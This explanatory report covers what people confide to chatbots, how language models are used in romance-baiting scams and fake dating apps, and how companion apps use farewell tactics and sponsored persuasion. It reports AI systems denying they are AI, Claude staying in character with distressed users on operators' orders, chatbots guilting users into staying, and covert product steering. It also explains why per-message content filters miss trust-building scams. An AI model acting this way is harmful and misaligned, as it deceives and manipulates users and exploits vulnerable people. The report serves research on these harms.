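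Participants disclosed less to the more confiding robot and felt less well coordinated with it. The result for disclosure was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and each group had only 25 people, so the study needs repeating. The researchers suggest three explanations, partly based on interviews. Personal stories may not suit a robot arm, which looks like a tool. Some participants found its remarks insincere, or did not think it had said anything about itself. Others may have worried that it would repeat what they told it. One assumed the robot would pass the conversation on to another worker and "didn't say anything afterwards".

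That participant had used the robot's own stories as evidence of where private remarks might end up. Most chatbots give no such hint, because they don't mention what other users have told them. People volunteered less to the confiding version of the robot, but they still answered direct questions, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Pineda and colleagues therefore advise designers who want people to open up to an industrial robot to have it rely more on asking questions than on telling stories about itself.

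### What people tell ChatGPT

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Participants requested their data from OpenAI and donated it, so most of the conversations took place before they knew researchers would read them. Early on, 60 to 70 per cent of participants disclosed personal data. The share rose steadily to over 90 per cent after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The kinds of data also became more varied.

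People disclosed personal data more often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion. Over 35 per cent of their messages then contained such data, compared with 18 to 20 per cent when they used it as an adviser or an assistant. They also disclosed personal data in 26 per cent of exchanges where ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way, for example by saying it was glad, compared with 20 per cent of other exchanges.

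These figures fit the idea that rapport encourages disclosure, but they don't establish it. Someone who has just quarrelled with his wife is likely both to want a companion and to mention his wife. Subject matter clearly has a strong effect too, since more than half of conversations about job hunting or drafting emails contained personal data, and people include their work history in a job application with or without rapport. The rise over time may partly reflect heavier use, because more conversations give people more chances to mention something personal. The sample is also unusual, because everyone in it had at least 100 conversations and was willing to hand them over for a few dollars.

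ChatGPT's tendency to end replies with a question or suggestion may also have contributed. The share of conversations in which users took up at least one of these rose from about 11 per cent before GPT-4o to almost 50 per cent. Personal data appeared in about 60 per cent of those conversations, compared with about 40 per cent of those in which users took up none. Part of this difference comes from the definition, because Karnam and colleagues counted supplying requested information as taking up a suggestion. Still, an ordinary assistant that answers and then asks a question follows much the same pattern as the help-first chatbot in Zhan's experiment, though without a hidden purpose. Many of its questions will improve the next answer, which gives the user another reason to share something personal.

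### How confiding deepens

According to social penetration theory (Altman and Taylor, 1973), people gradually disclose more as a relationship develops, both in breadth (the range of topics) and in depth (how intimate the topics are). Kwok, Ning and colleagues divided depth into four levels in *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) and wrote a program to produce examples. At the first level, a designer mentions sketching a new device. At the second, she says she loves handling prototypes, and at the third, she wonders whether she really wants a more senior job. At the fourth, she admits that her chest tightens before she sends off her work because she feels like a fraud.

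Users of companion apps describe a similar progression. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 of them, aged 18 to 44, most of whom mainly used Replika. One shared basic things at first, then more as the chatbot came to seem more human. Several said the chatbot's memory of past conversations made them feel heard and led them to share more than they had intended. Another said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Some were more careful with ChatGPT, which one described as a "very intelligent box" to put information into.

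Memory may matter less than these users believed, because some of the closeness they credited to being remembered seems to come from repeated contact. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some people, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. For others, it had their answers to a long questionnaire, and for the rest it had no information about them. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had information about them, though patterns of self-disclosure did vary with the type of personalisation.

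Confiding in a model can also change how it replies. Kwok and colleagues simulated users with a program so they could keep a message the same while varying what came before it. The models responded differently depending on how much the simulated user had already confided, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of things. Many of the differences lasted for several turns after the conversation had returned to lighter subjects. The models differed most consistently from human supporters when users drew back after opening up. The study used simulated users, so it can't measure how quickly real people confide. But someone who asks for advice after confiding for an hour may get a different answer from someone who asks the same question at the start.

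### Trusting the companion, doubting the company

Many of the companion chatbot users Chiu and Foote interviewed trusted the chatbot but were wary of the company that ran it. They felt safer confiding in it than in friends because it couldn't gossip to anyone they knew. One said there was "no risk at all" of Replika telling anyone. That is reasonable as far as friends and relatives are concerned, but every message also goes to the company, which may store it and use it in ways the user can't see.

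As a precaution, most of these users withheld photographs, surnames or social security numbers, or used false names and separate email addresses. A few trusted the company or had stopped worrying. Several were more afraid that the company would lose their conversations than that it held too much information about them. The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers found participants through a Replika forum and a recruitment site.

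A false name also protects people less than they might think. Zhan and colleagues had permission to publish anonymised versions of their participants' conversations but decided not to. Names and addresses were easy to replace, but the remaining details, such as the years in which someone finished a doctorate, changed jobs and started a popular course, could still be enough to identify that person through an online search. The users in Chiu and Foote's study guarded obvious identifiers but shared stories much more freely, although stories can also identify people.

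### What the system keeps

ChatGPT can save what people tell it to memory, though they may think of the conversation as over when they close it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, compared what people told ChatGPT with what it saved, using 179,057 conversations donated in February 2026 by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21 per cent of the conversations contained personal health information. The definition was broad, and the largest group was details such as age, sex or occupation that people gave as background to a health question. About 16 per cent of the health disclosures were about symptoms, and 8 per cent were about matters that often carry a stigma, including mental illness and sexually transmitted infections.

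ChatGPT had saved 7,051 memory entries for 766 of these users. By the same broad definition, 41 per cent of the entries contained health information, though fewer than one entry in five scored above the lowest level of privacy risk. In 95 per cent of cases, the user's preceding message had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything, although OpenAI told users on its help page at the time that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered.

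When ChatGPT saves something without being asked, it sometimes displays a notice that it has updated its memory, although Zaman and Hoque found in their tests that the notice did not always appear. Users could also delete entries or turn memory off. The researchers did not ask participants what they expected, and rely on earlier studies for their claim that people assume a disclosure stays within one chat. They also suggest that ChatGPT's sympathetic manner encourages people to disclose health details, but they did not test this.

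Their examples do show how saving a remark can change its meaning. Someone asks about a cough and a fever, and the memory entry describes a user who has a persistent cough and a fever in the evenings. The person may be well within a week, but the entry stays until someone removes it. OpenAI has since introduced a system that builds its picture of the user in the background from many conversations, which makes it even harder for people to know which remarks it has kept.

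### When candour helps and when it harms

People often need to disclose private facts to get good advice. Neither a doctor nor a chatbot can take account of a pregnancy or a drinking problem that someone conceals. Zaman and Hoque point out that many people in the four countries they studied face crowded clinics, high fees and a shortage of doctors. For someone in that position, telling a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms may be the quickest way to learn that the symptoms are serious. Users benefit when a chatbot's friendly manner makes such symptoms easier to mention.

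Whether such candour is harmful depends largely on who receives the information and what the user believes about that. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that each setting has its own rules about where information may go, and that breaking them violates privacy. Patients, for example, expect their doctor to write down what they say and keep it confidential. A user who knows that a company stores her messages and decides that the advice is worth it has agreed to the storage, but she has not agreed to how her messages are handled if she thinks that nobody keeps them or that the chatbot's promise of confidentiality binds the people who run it.

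Rapport makes such mistakes more likely because users focus on the chatbot, which seems kind and discreet, rather than on whoever operates it. In Zhan's experiment, people could not tell from the empathetic chatbot's tone where their answers would go. They trusted it as much as the harmless one, although it was instructed to collect their data.

Users can also expose other people. Facts about family and friends were among the most common disclosures in the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues studied. The woman with the savings account had spent three weeks describing a quarrel with her sister, who had no chance to object.

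## Building trust over days in order to defraud

Fraudsters also collect personal facts, partly to work out who is worth pursuing. Some spend weeks winning a person's trust before they mention money. Language models can do much of this work, and scam organisations already use them for parts of it. It is harder to say how much this adds to victims' losses, because victims often don't know whether a machine wrote to them.

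### How romance-baiting works

In a romance-baiting scam, someone pretends to be a friend or lover for weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. The scam is better known as "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) divides the scam into three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction.

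Contact often begins with a text apparently sent to the wrong number. In an example based on genuine messages, "Nicole" asks for Mary, apologises for bothering a stranger and keeps chatting. Within a few conversations, the scammer has to learn the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and experience of investing. The scammer's team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, so those who remain are often less likely than most to check what they are told.

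While building trust, the scammer writes to the victim every day, reminds them to eat lunch, shares an invented past and gradually shows signs of wealth. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The scammers chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it, and because it suggested that she had her own money and wasn't after theirs.

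In the last stage, a senior scammer takes over the account and introduces a fake trading platform. The victim sees early gains and can often withdraw some real money, which makes the platform look genuine. The scammer then presses the victim to invest larger sums. If the victim tries to withdraw those sums, the scammer invents fees, freezes the trading account or blames "system errors". Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

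Some victims object. One told the researchers about refusing for a long time and saying plainly that the investment looked risky. The scammer kept the conversation going by praising this caution and apologising for any discomfort. He then asked the victim to help manage his own account, and began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together. The victim gradually gave in.

### Why the middle stage suits language models

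Trust-building takes up most of the time, and together with first contact it takes up most of the staff. Gressel and colleagues mapped a division of about 300 people in a compound in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that personnel managers had confirmed. About 87 per cent of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13 per cent handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The proportions may differ in other divisions.

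The work in this kind of fraud is mainly typing scripted messages to dozens of people at once, which a language model can do in many languages and at any hour. Most of the messages are harmless in themselves, such as asking whether someone slept well, as a friend would, so a model can write them without producing anything that looks criminal.

Models are less suited to extraction, the last stage of the scam. It is short, a mistake can waste weeks of preparation, and the scammer has to run the fake platform while improvising when a victim resists. Of the 145 insiders interviewed, 127 described handing victims over to someone else at set points. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep handling extraction even if the earlier stages are automated.

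### What insiders say about AI

The interviews took place between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 people with higher or more specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims.

From late 2024 the interviews specifically covered AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. They commonly used it to translate, to rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone and to draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. One insider, who spoke no English, said "It is all ChatGPT now" and preferred it to Google Translate because it could vary the emotional tone. Many had also used software that changed their faces on video calls. Fewer than 35 per cent described attempts to automate the work, such as having one worker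 use a model to answer several victims at once.

No interviewee reported a scam that AI had run from start to finish, or even a trust-building stage it had run alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models. But most interviewees were low-level workers, who may not have known what the technical teams were trying. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the sample can't show how common each practice is across the industry.

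*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, supports the general picture. It describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella, using software built on American companies' AI models. He had four days to make each victim fall in love, and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out indicate that he approached some 50,000 people in a month, most of whom may never have lost anything.

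### A week of texting with a hidden AI

To test whether an AI could build trust on its own, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university and its networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Thirty-two people enrolled and agreed to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member, and the other was an AI system that wrote its messages mainly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Participants did not learn that one partner was an AI until the end.

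The human and AI partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversations platonic. The human partners had six hours of training. The AI wrote short, informal messages with human-like delays, and got back in touch after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's fake investment platform.

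Ten people withdrew. The remaining 14 women and eight men, from 12 countries, then rated each partner on several questionnaires. The AI scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007), with its clearest leads on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and sense of connection (p = 0.020). Emotional trust included whether participants felt they could confide in the partner. The evidence that the AI also led on reliability, which included whether the partner would keep a promise, was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

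When asked to install the app, 46 per cent of participants did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human, or about 10 people against 4. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no test. Because every participant dealt with both partners, its significance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

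### How participants explained away their doubts

Some participants briefly suspected that their AI partner was not human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. One became suspicious because the answers were so "nice and caring", and asked the partner whether he was using AI to write them. The partner said he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. By the end, the participant was convinced that the partner was a programmer who worked from home, got bored and missed his parents.

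The AI also made obvious mistakes. It forgot one participant's name and introduced itself to someone it had already met. Participants accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Weizenbaum expected too many odd replies to break the illusion, but in this trial the mistakes may have strengthened it, because people also forget names and apologise for it.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias may explain why the signs seemed clear after the reveal, but it can't explain why so many participants picked the right partner. They must have noticed real differences during the week but had no reason to treat them as evidence that one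 partner was an AI.

### How much weight the trial can bear

The study had 22 participants, so a few different decisions would have changed the result for the app considerably. Nearly a third of those who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. People who enjoyed the chats were probably more likely to stay, which adds to the uncertainty.

The comparison with human scammers is the weakest part of the study. University staff with six hours of training stood in for scammers who may have months of practice and face violence if they miss quotas. Participants typically sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, which may have done better partly because it chatted more readily than someone doing so as a work assignment. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better than the staff did.

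The two partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which students and graduates may have found more useful whoever recommended it. Every participant had a week of friendly messages before the request, so the trial can't show how many would have installed the apps if a stranger had asked. Installing a harmless app is also much less risky than investing savings, so the 46 per cent can't be used to estimate how many people would send money.

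The study differed from real scams in other ways too. The participants were well educated and probably more used to technology than many victims, so they may have been harder to fool. But they had agreed to talk to both partners every day, whereas most people who receive a stranger's text can ignore it. They may also have felt safe because a university had arranged the introductions.

Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported the result as bots being 2.5 times more effective. That ratio compares the 10 people with the 4, none of whom lost anything. The evidence better supports a more modest reading, that in early 2025 an AI could pass as human for a week of texting and win the emotional trust of educated adults. Newer models are considerably more capable, so there is little reason to think this has become harder.

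### Why content filters missed the trust-building

Companies can run messages through a content filter, a program that flags harmful text. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, which covered making contact and building trust but not taking the victim's money. Three experts on these scams checked 40 per cent of the conversations for realism. For comparison, the model also wrote 250 each of tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats.

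The table shows the percentage of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

None of the three filters correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations. The researchers found that every flag on these conversations was a mistake, including those behind OpenAI's figure of 18.8 per cent. In one case, the filter classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

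The filters from OpenAI and Google mainly look for abusive language and missed every other scam too, so their failure reveals little about romance-baiting in particular. Meta's result is more informative, because its filter caught most of the tax and shopping scams. Those contained threats, urgent demands or pressure to return money, while the romance-baiting conversations consisted of friendly messages. Any filter that judges friendly messages one at a time will struggle to catch the scams without also flagging messages from real friends. A tool that follows a whole conversation has more evidence, and *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes one that labels the stage a suspected scam has reached.

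Asking the other party whether they are an AI is not a reliable check either, because scammers could make the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the study deny it, regardless of AI labelling laws.

### Is AI now cheaper than forced labour?

The cost barrier that insiders described may be disappearing. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents attempt romance scams in a simulated online world. They found that medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could cut the cost by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour.

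The experiment gave 19 models ten attempts each, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). The agents used a dating site, a social network and an email service. In 21 of the 190 attempts, all with open models, an agent got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer with payment details. The successful attempts cost about 20 cents each on average in model use.

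The researchers had programmed the simulated targets to comply, so the experiment shows that some models can carry out the steps of the scam, but not that real people would fall for it. Real people stop replying, ask awkward questions and report accounts. A scammer would also have to pay for the conversations that failed, so the cost per actual victim would be much higher than 20 cents. Whether a model would cost less per victim than a trafficked worker depends on how many targets each could persuade, which the simulation couldn't measure.

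Francis and colleagues also found that the safeguards of the most advanced commercial models held up, but the researchers didn't try to get around those safeguards, and their agents had to complete the whole scam, including the request for money. The insiders in Gressel's study instead gave ChatGPT smaller jobs, such as translating a message, which look innocent on their own.

### A dating service run largely by AI

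A case from April 2026 shows that a commercial model can also sustain long relationships under false pretences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps "designed to defraud users", whose operators used Claude. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), the operators were a studio in China that had more than 20 versions of its app for American users. The studio claimed that everyone on the apps was human, but three in four profiles were AI.

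凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese account of the case, reports that more than 4,700 AI characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, which works out at no more than about 94 per person on average. The operators told Claude never to admit to being a bot and to move each relationship through planned stages. Their system also marked users who had begun to suspect the truth. Users had to buy credits to keep matching and chatting, so the operators earned money from the conversations and didn't need a fake investment at the end.

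When a user asked for a video call or a photograph, a paid worker could step in. Another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), notes that seeing a match on camera was once enough to prove that someone was there. In these apps, a call could prove that a person existed, but not that they had written the messages. Even the workers' own messages came largely from AI, which gave them three replies to choose from.

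In a few of the conversations that Anthropic examined, users revealed that they were seriously ill or in great distress. Claude identified the possible harm in its internal reasoning but stayed in character and continued. The explanation for the filters' failure only partly fits these cases, because the model had evidence that something was wrong.

Everything known about the operation comes from Anthropic, and nobody has independently confirmed it. The company closed the accounts involved and passed information about the apps to Apple and Google. It says it chose the cases in its report because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such services are.

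### What the official losses include

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $929 million to confidence and romance fraud in 2025, and $8.6 billion to investment fraud. Romance-baiting scams have features of both, so neither figure measures them well. Techlicious reports that older victims accounted for $584 million of the romance losses, or nearly two-thirds. Total romance losses rose by 38 per cent in a year, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (2026). These figures cover fraud with or without AI, and the rise alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

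The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints with losses of more than $893 million, or about 2 per cent of the year's roughly one million complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The $893 million is close to the total for romance fraud, but it covers many kinds of crime. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026) lists romance scams alongside fake jobs, fraudulent investments and business email fraud.

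The AI total probably leaves out many cases, since victims can report only what they know or suspect. The participants in Gressel's trial texted an AI for a week, and nearly all of those who suspected it was an AI changed their minds. If a real scammer had then taken their money, most would have had no reason to mention AI in a complaint. A complaint that does mention AI doesn't prove that a machine built the victim's trust, because the scammer may have used AI only for a photograph or a cloned voice. For the dating apps, Anthropic could count the AI characters and their messages, but it published no figure for users' losses.

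## How companion apps use attachment to keep and sell to users

Like the fake dating apps that ran on Claude, ordinary companion apps tend to earn more when people talk for longer, but their makers say openly that the companion is an AI. Users mainly need two defences, the ability to leave and the ability to refuse an offer. In recent experiments, a chatbot's reply to a goodbye kept people from leaving right away, and chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products without most of them noticing. There is less evidence that attachment is what weakens these defences.

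### How attachment becomes revenue

Companion apps make money through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular ones. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all except Flourish, a wellness app, sold premium extras. A user who has grown fond of a character has a reason to return, and each visit gives the company more information about her and another chance to show her an advertisement or sell her an upgrade.

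Companies can also use measurements of users' behaviour to refine the design. Suppose a company tries two versions of a character and finds that people talk to one of them for three minutes longer. If it keeps that version without asking why, it may have selected a character that makes people feel guilty about leaving, although nobody set out to build one. Other features are more clearly meant to bring people back. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that unlock new abilities for frequent users, and others programmed to seem as if they need a visit every day.

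Devoted users do not guarantee a profit. Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the winning bid for the app at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts.

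Under the proposed sale of Character.AI, adults' chat histories would pass to the new owner so that they can keep talking to their characters, but the accounts of under-18s would not. Users who were content for Character.AI to hold their secrets did not choose this new owner. Character.AI says the deal is not a sale of data to a data buyer. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted nine conditions on user data, none of which appeared in the standard sale contract. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

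### How many people use AI as a companion

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. In most countries, the most common rating of the companionship was medium.

About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.

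For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps, and 4 per cent did so every day.

### What apps reply when users say goodbye

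Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. In three collections of conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye lets the app detect that a user is about to leave while she can still read a reply.

To test how apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then send a standard goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of the six apps, starting a new conversation or account each time. Two people then judged whether each reply was manipulative.

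| App | Replies judged manipulative (%) |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0 |
| Talkie | 57.0 |
| Replika | 31.0 |
| Character.AI | 26.5 |
| Chai | 13.5 |
| Flourish | 0.0 |

The often-quoted average of 37.4 per cent leaves out Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31.2 per cent. The paper's summary describes "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. The goodbyes came from a prepared list, and GPT-4o wrote the user's other messages. Since each chat was new and short, the replies did not depend on a long relationship.

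The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Other chatbots implied that leaving would hurt them ("I exist solely for you"), demanded an answer, or hinted at something worth staying for. Some described holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm, and a few ignored the goodbye.

### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4. The software then told them to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a kind farewell or one of the five tactics, and participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

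| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps (%) | Seconds spent after it | Messages sent after it | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5 | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Holding the user back | 13.4 | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8 | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2 | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
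| "I exist solely for you" | 21.1 | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the kind farewell did. The paper's headline figure is a 14-fold increase in the number of messages, from a baseline of almost none. The tactic that kept people longest added about 82 seconds.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative message, and in 75 per cent of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43 per cent replied politely. When the chatbot told one participant that it feared being left alone, the participant reassured it, "You have been more than enough". Richard Dawkins described a similar courtesy towards Claude, but in these conversations politeness delayed people who had already said goodbye.

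Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". According to participants' ratings, enjoyment was not why they stayed. Anger was linked to sending more messages but not to staying longer, perhaps because people told the chatbot off and then left.

Part of the effect may be ordinary turn-taking, because "one more thing" invites a reply, unlike "take care". A human friend who said the same would probably have kept people talking too. The participants also said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who had to leave.

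The most effective tactic did not need much rapport either. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. But ten minutes is a small difference compared with months of daily confiding, and the researchers did not repeat this test with the tactics that rely on guilt. A long-standing user might find "I exist solely for you" much harder to ignore than someone who started using the chatbot 15 minutes ago.

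The ratings in the last column suggest that customers' displeasure would discourage companies from using some tactics but not others. People said they would be more likely to abandon an app whose chatbot held them back or pleaded with them. They rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it made them no more inclined to stop using the app. They were only predicting how they would respond to an imaginary product, but if real users react the same way, the tactic that keeps people chatting longest would also lose the company the fewest customers.

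### Deliberate tactics, role-play and training

The audit shows how often the replies occurred, but not whether anyone intended them. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the replies came from developers' instructions, from optimising the models or from fine-tuning, or whether the designers knew how common they were.

Proving that a tactic is deliberate would require something like a system prompt or an internal document. For the fake dating apps, Anthropic had the operators' instructions to Claude. Flourish's score of zero shows that a company can avoid manipulative farewells, but not that the other five companies chose to use them. Flourish offers a single wellness companion, while most of the other apps offer a large cast of characters.

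Some of the replies may have been fiction that users want. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters that appeared on the screen, and Character.AI advertises that its users create the characters. A user who chooses a possessive vampire may be pleased when he blocks the door. One person quoted in PsyPost's *researchers identify three distinct faces of ai chatbot addiction* had no romantic options in real life and used role-play "to create stories and day dream". The audit did not separate such characters from those presented as ordinary friends. But even a user who wants the drama needs a way to leave the story, and the researchers' goodbyes, such as "I'm going offline now", sound like attempts to leave it.

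A chatbot can learn similar behaviour in training, without an instruction or a script. The human text it is trained on contains many reluctant goodbyes. Kirk and colleagues also argue that training on people's preferences in short conversations favours chatbots that seek a relationship, because these chatbots are most appealing at first.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The evidence for this argument comes from a four-week trial with the 2,028 British adults in Kirk's survey. The researchers adjusted the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a growing interest in the user. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers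 also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that could or couldn't draw on their earlier chats.

The next table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants gave their ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
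| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap did not change significantly |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, after adjusting for answers at the start |

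As the weeks passed, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the AI less engaging, but they became sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting. Addiction research makes the same distinction, since people can crave something they no longer enjoy much.

About 23 per cent of participants came to want their model more while liking it less. Some ratings would move this way by chance, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Relationship-seeking versions led to one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding versions, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

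Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, and the most intense one put people off. A company that wanted to maximise attachment would therefore not need an extremely affectionate chatbot. The peak was at 0.5 on the researchers' scale, where 0 is the unadjusted Llama model and 1 is the most intense version. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and models had become more relationship-seeking each year since 2023.

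The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but the benefit faded. After a month, these versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who talked about personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. A comparison with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had only one conversation, suggests that the personal conversations neither helped nor harmed people. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

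The trial is the strongest evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, though the effects were modest. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were about twice those after a single conversation, but relationship-seeking versions did not prompt significantly more goodbyes overall. Everyone had the same schedule of conversations, so the trial can't show how much more people would have used the model if they had been free to choose, or whether they would have paid for it.

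### Advertising inside the conversation

A chatbot that recommends products can make its sales pitch in the same friendly voice it uses for the rest of the conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose a book to receive from a catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

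| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Identified promoted books (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
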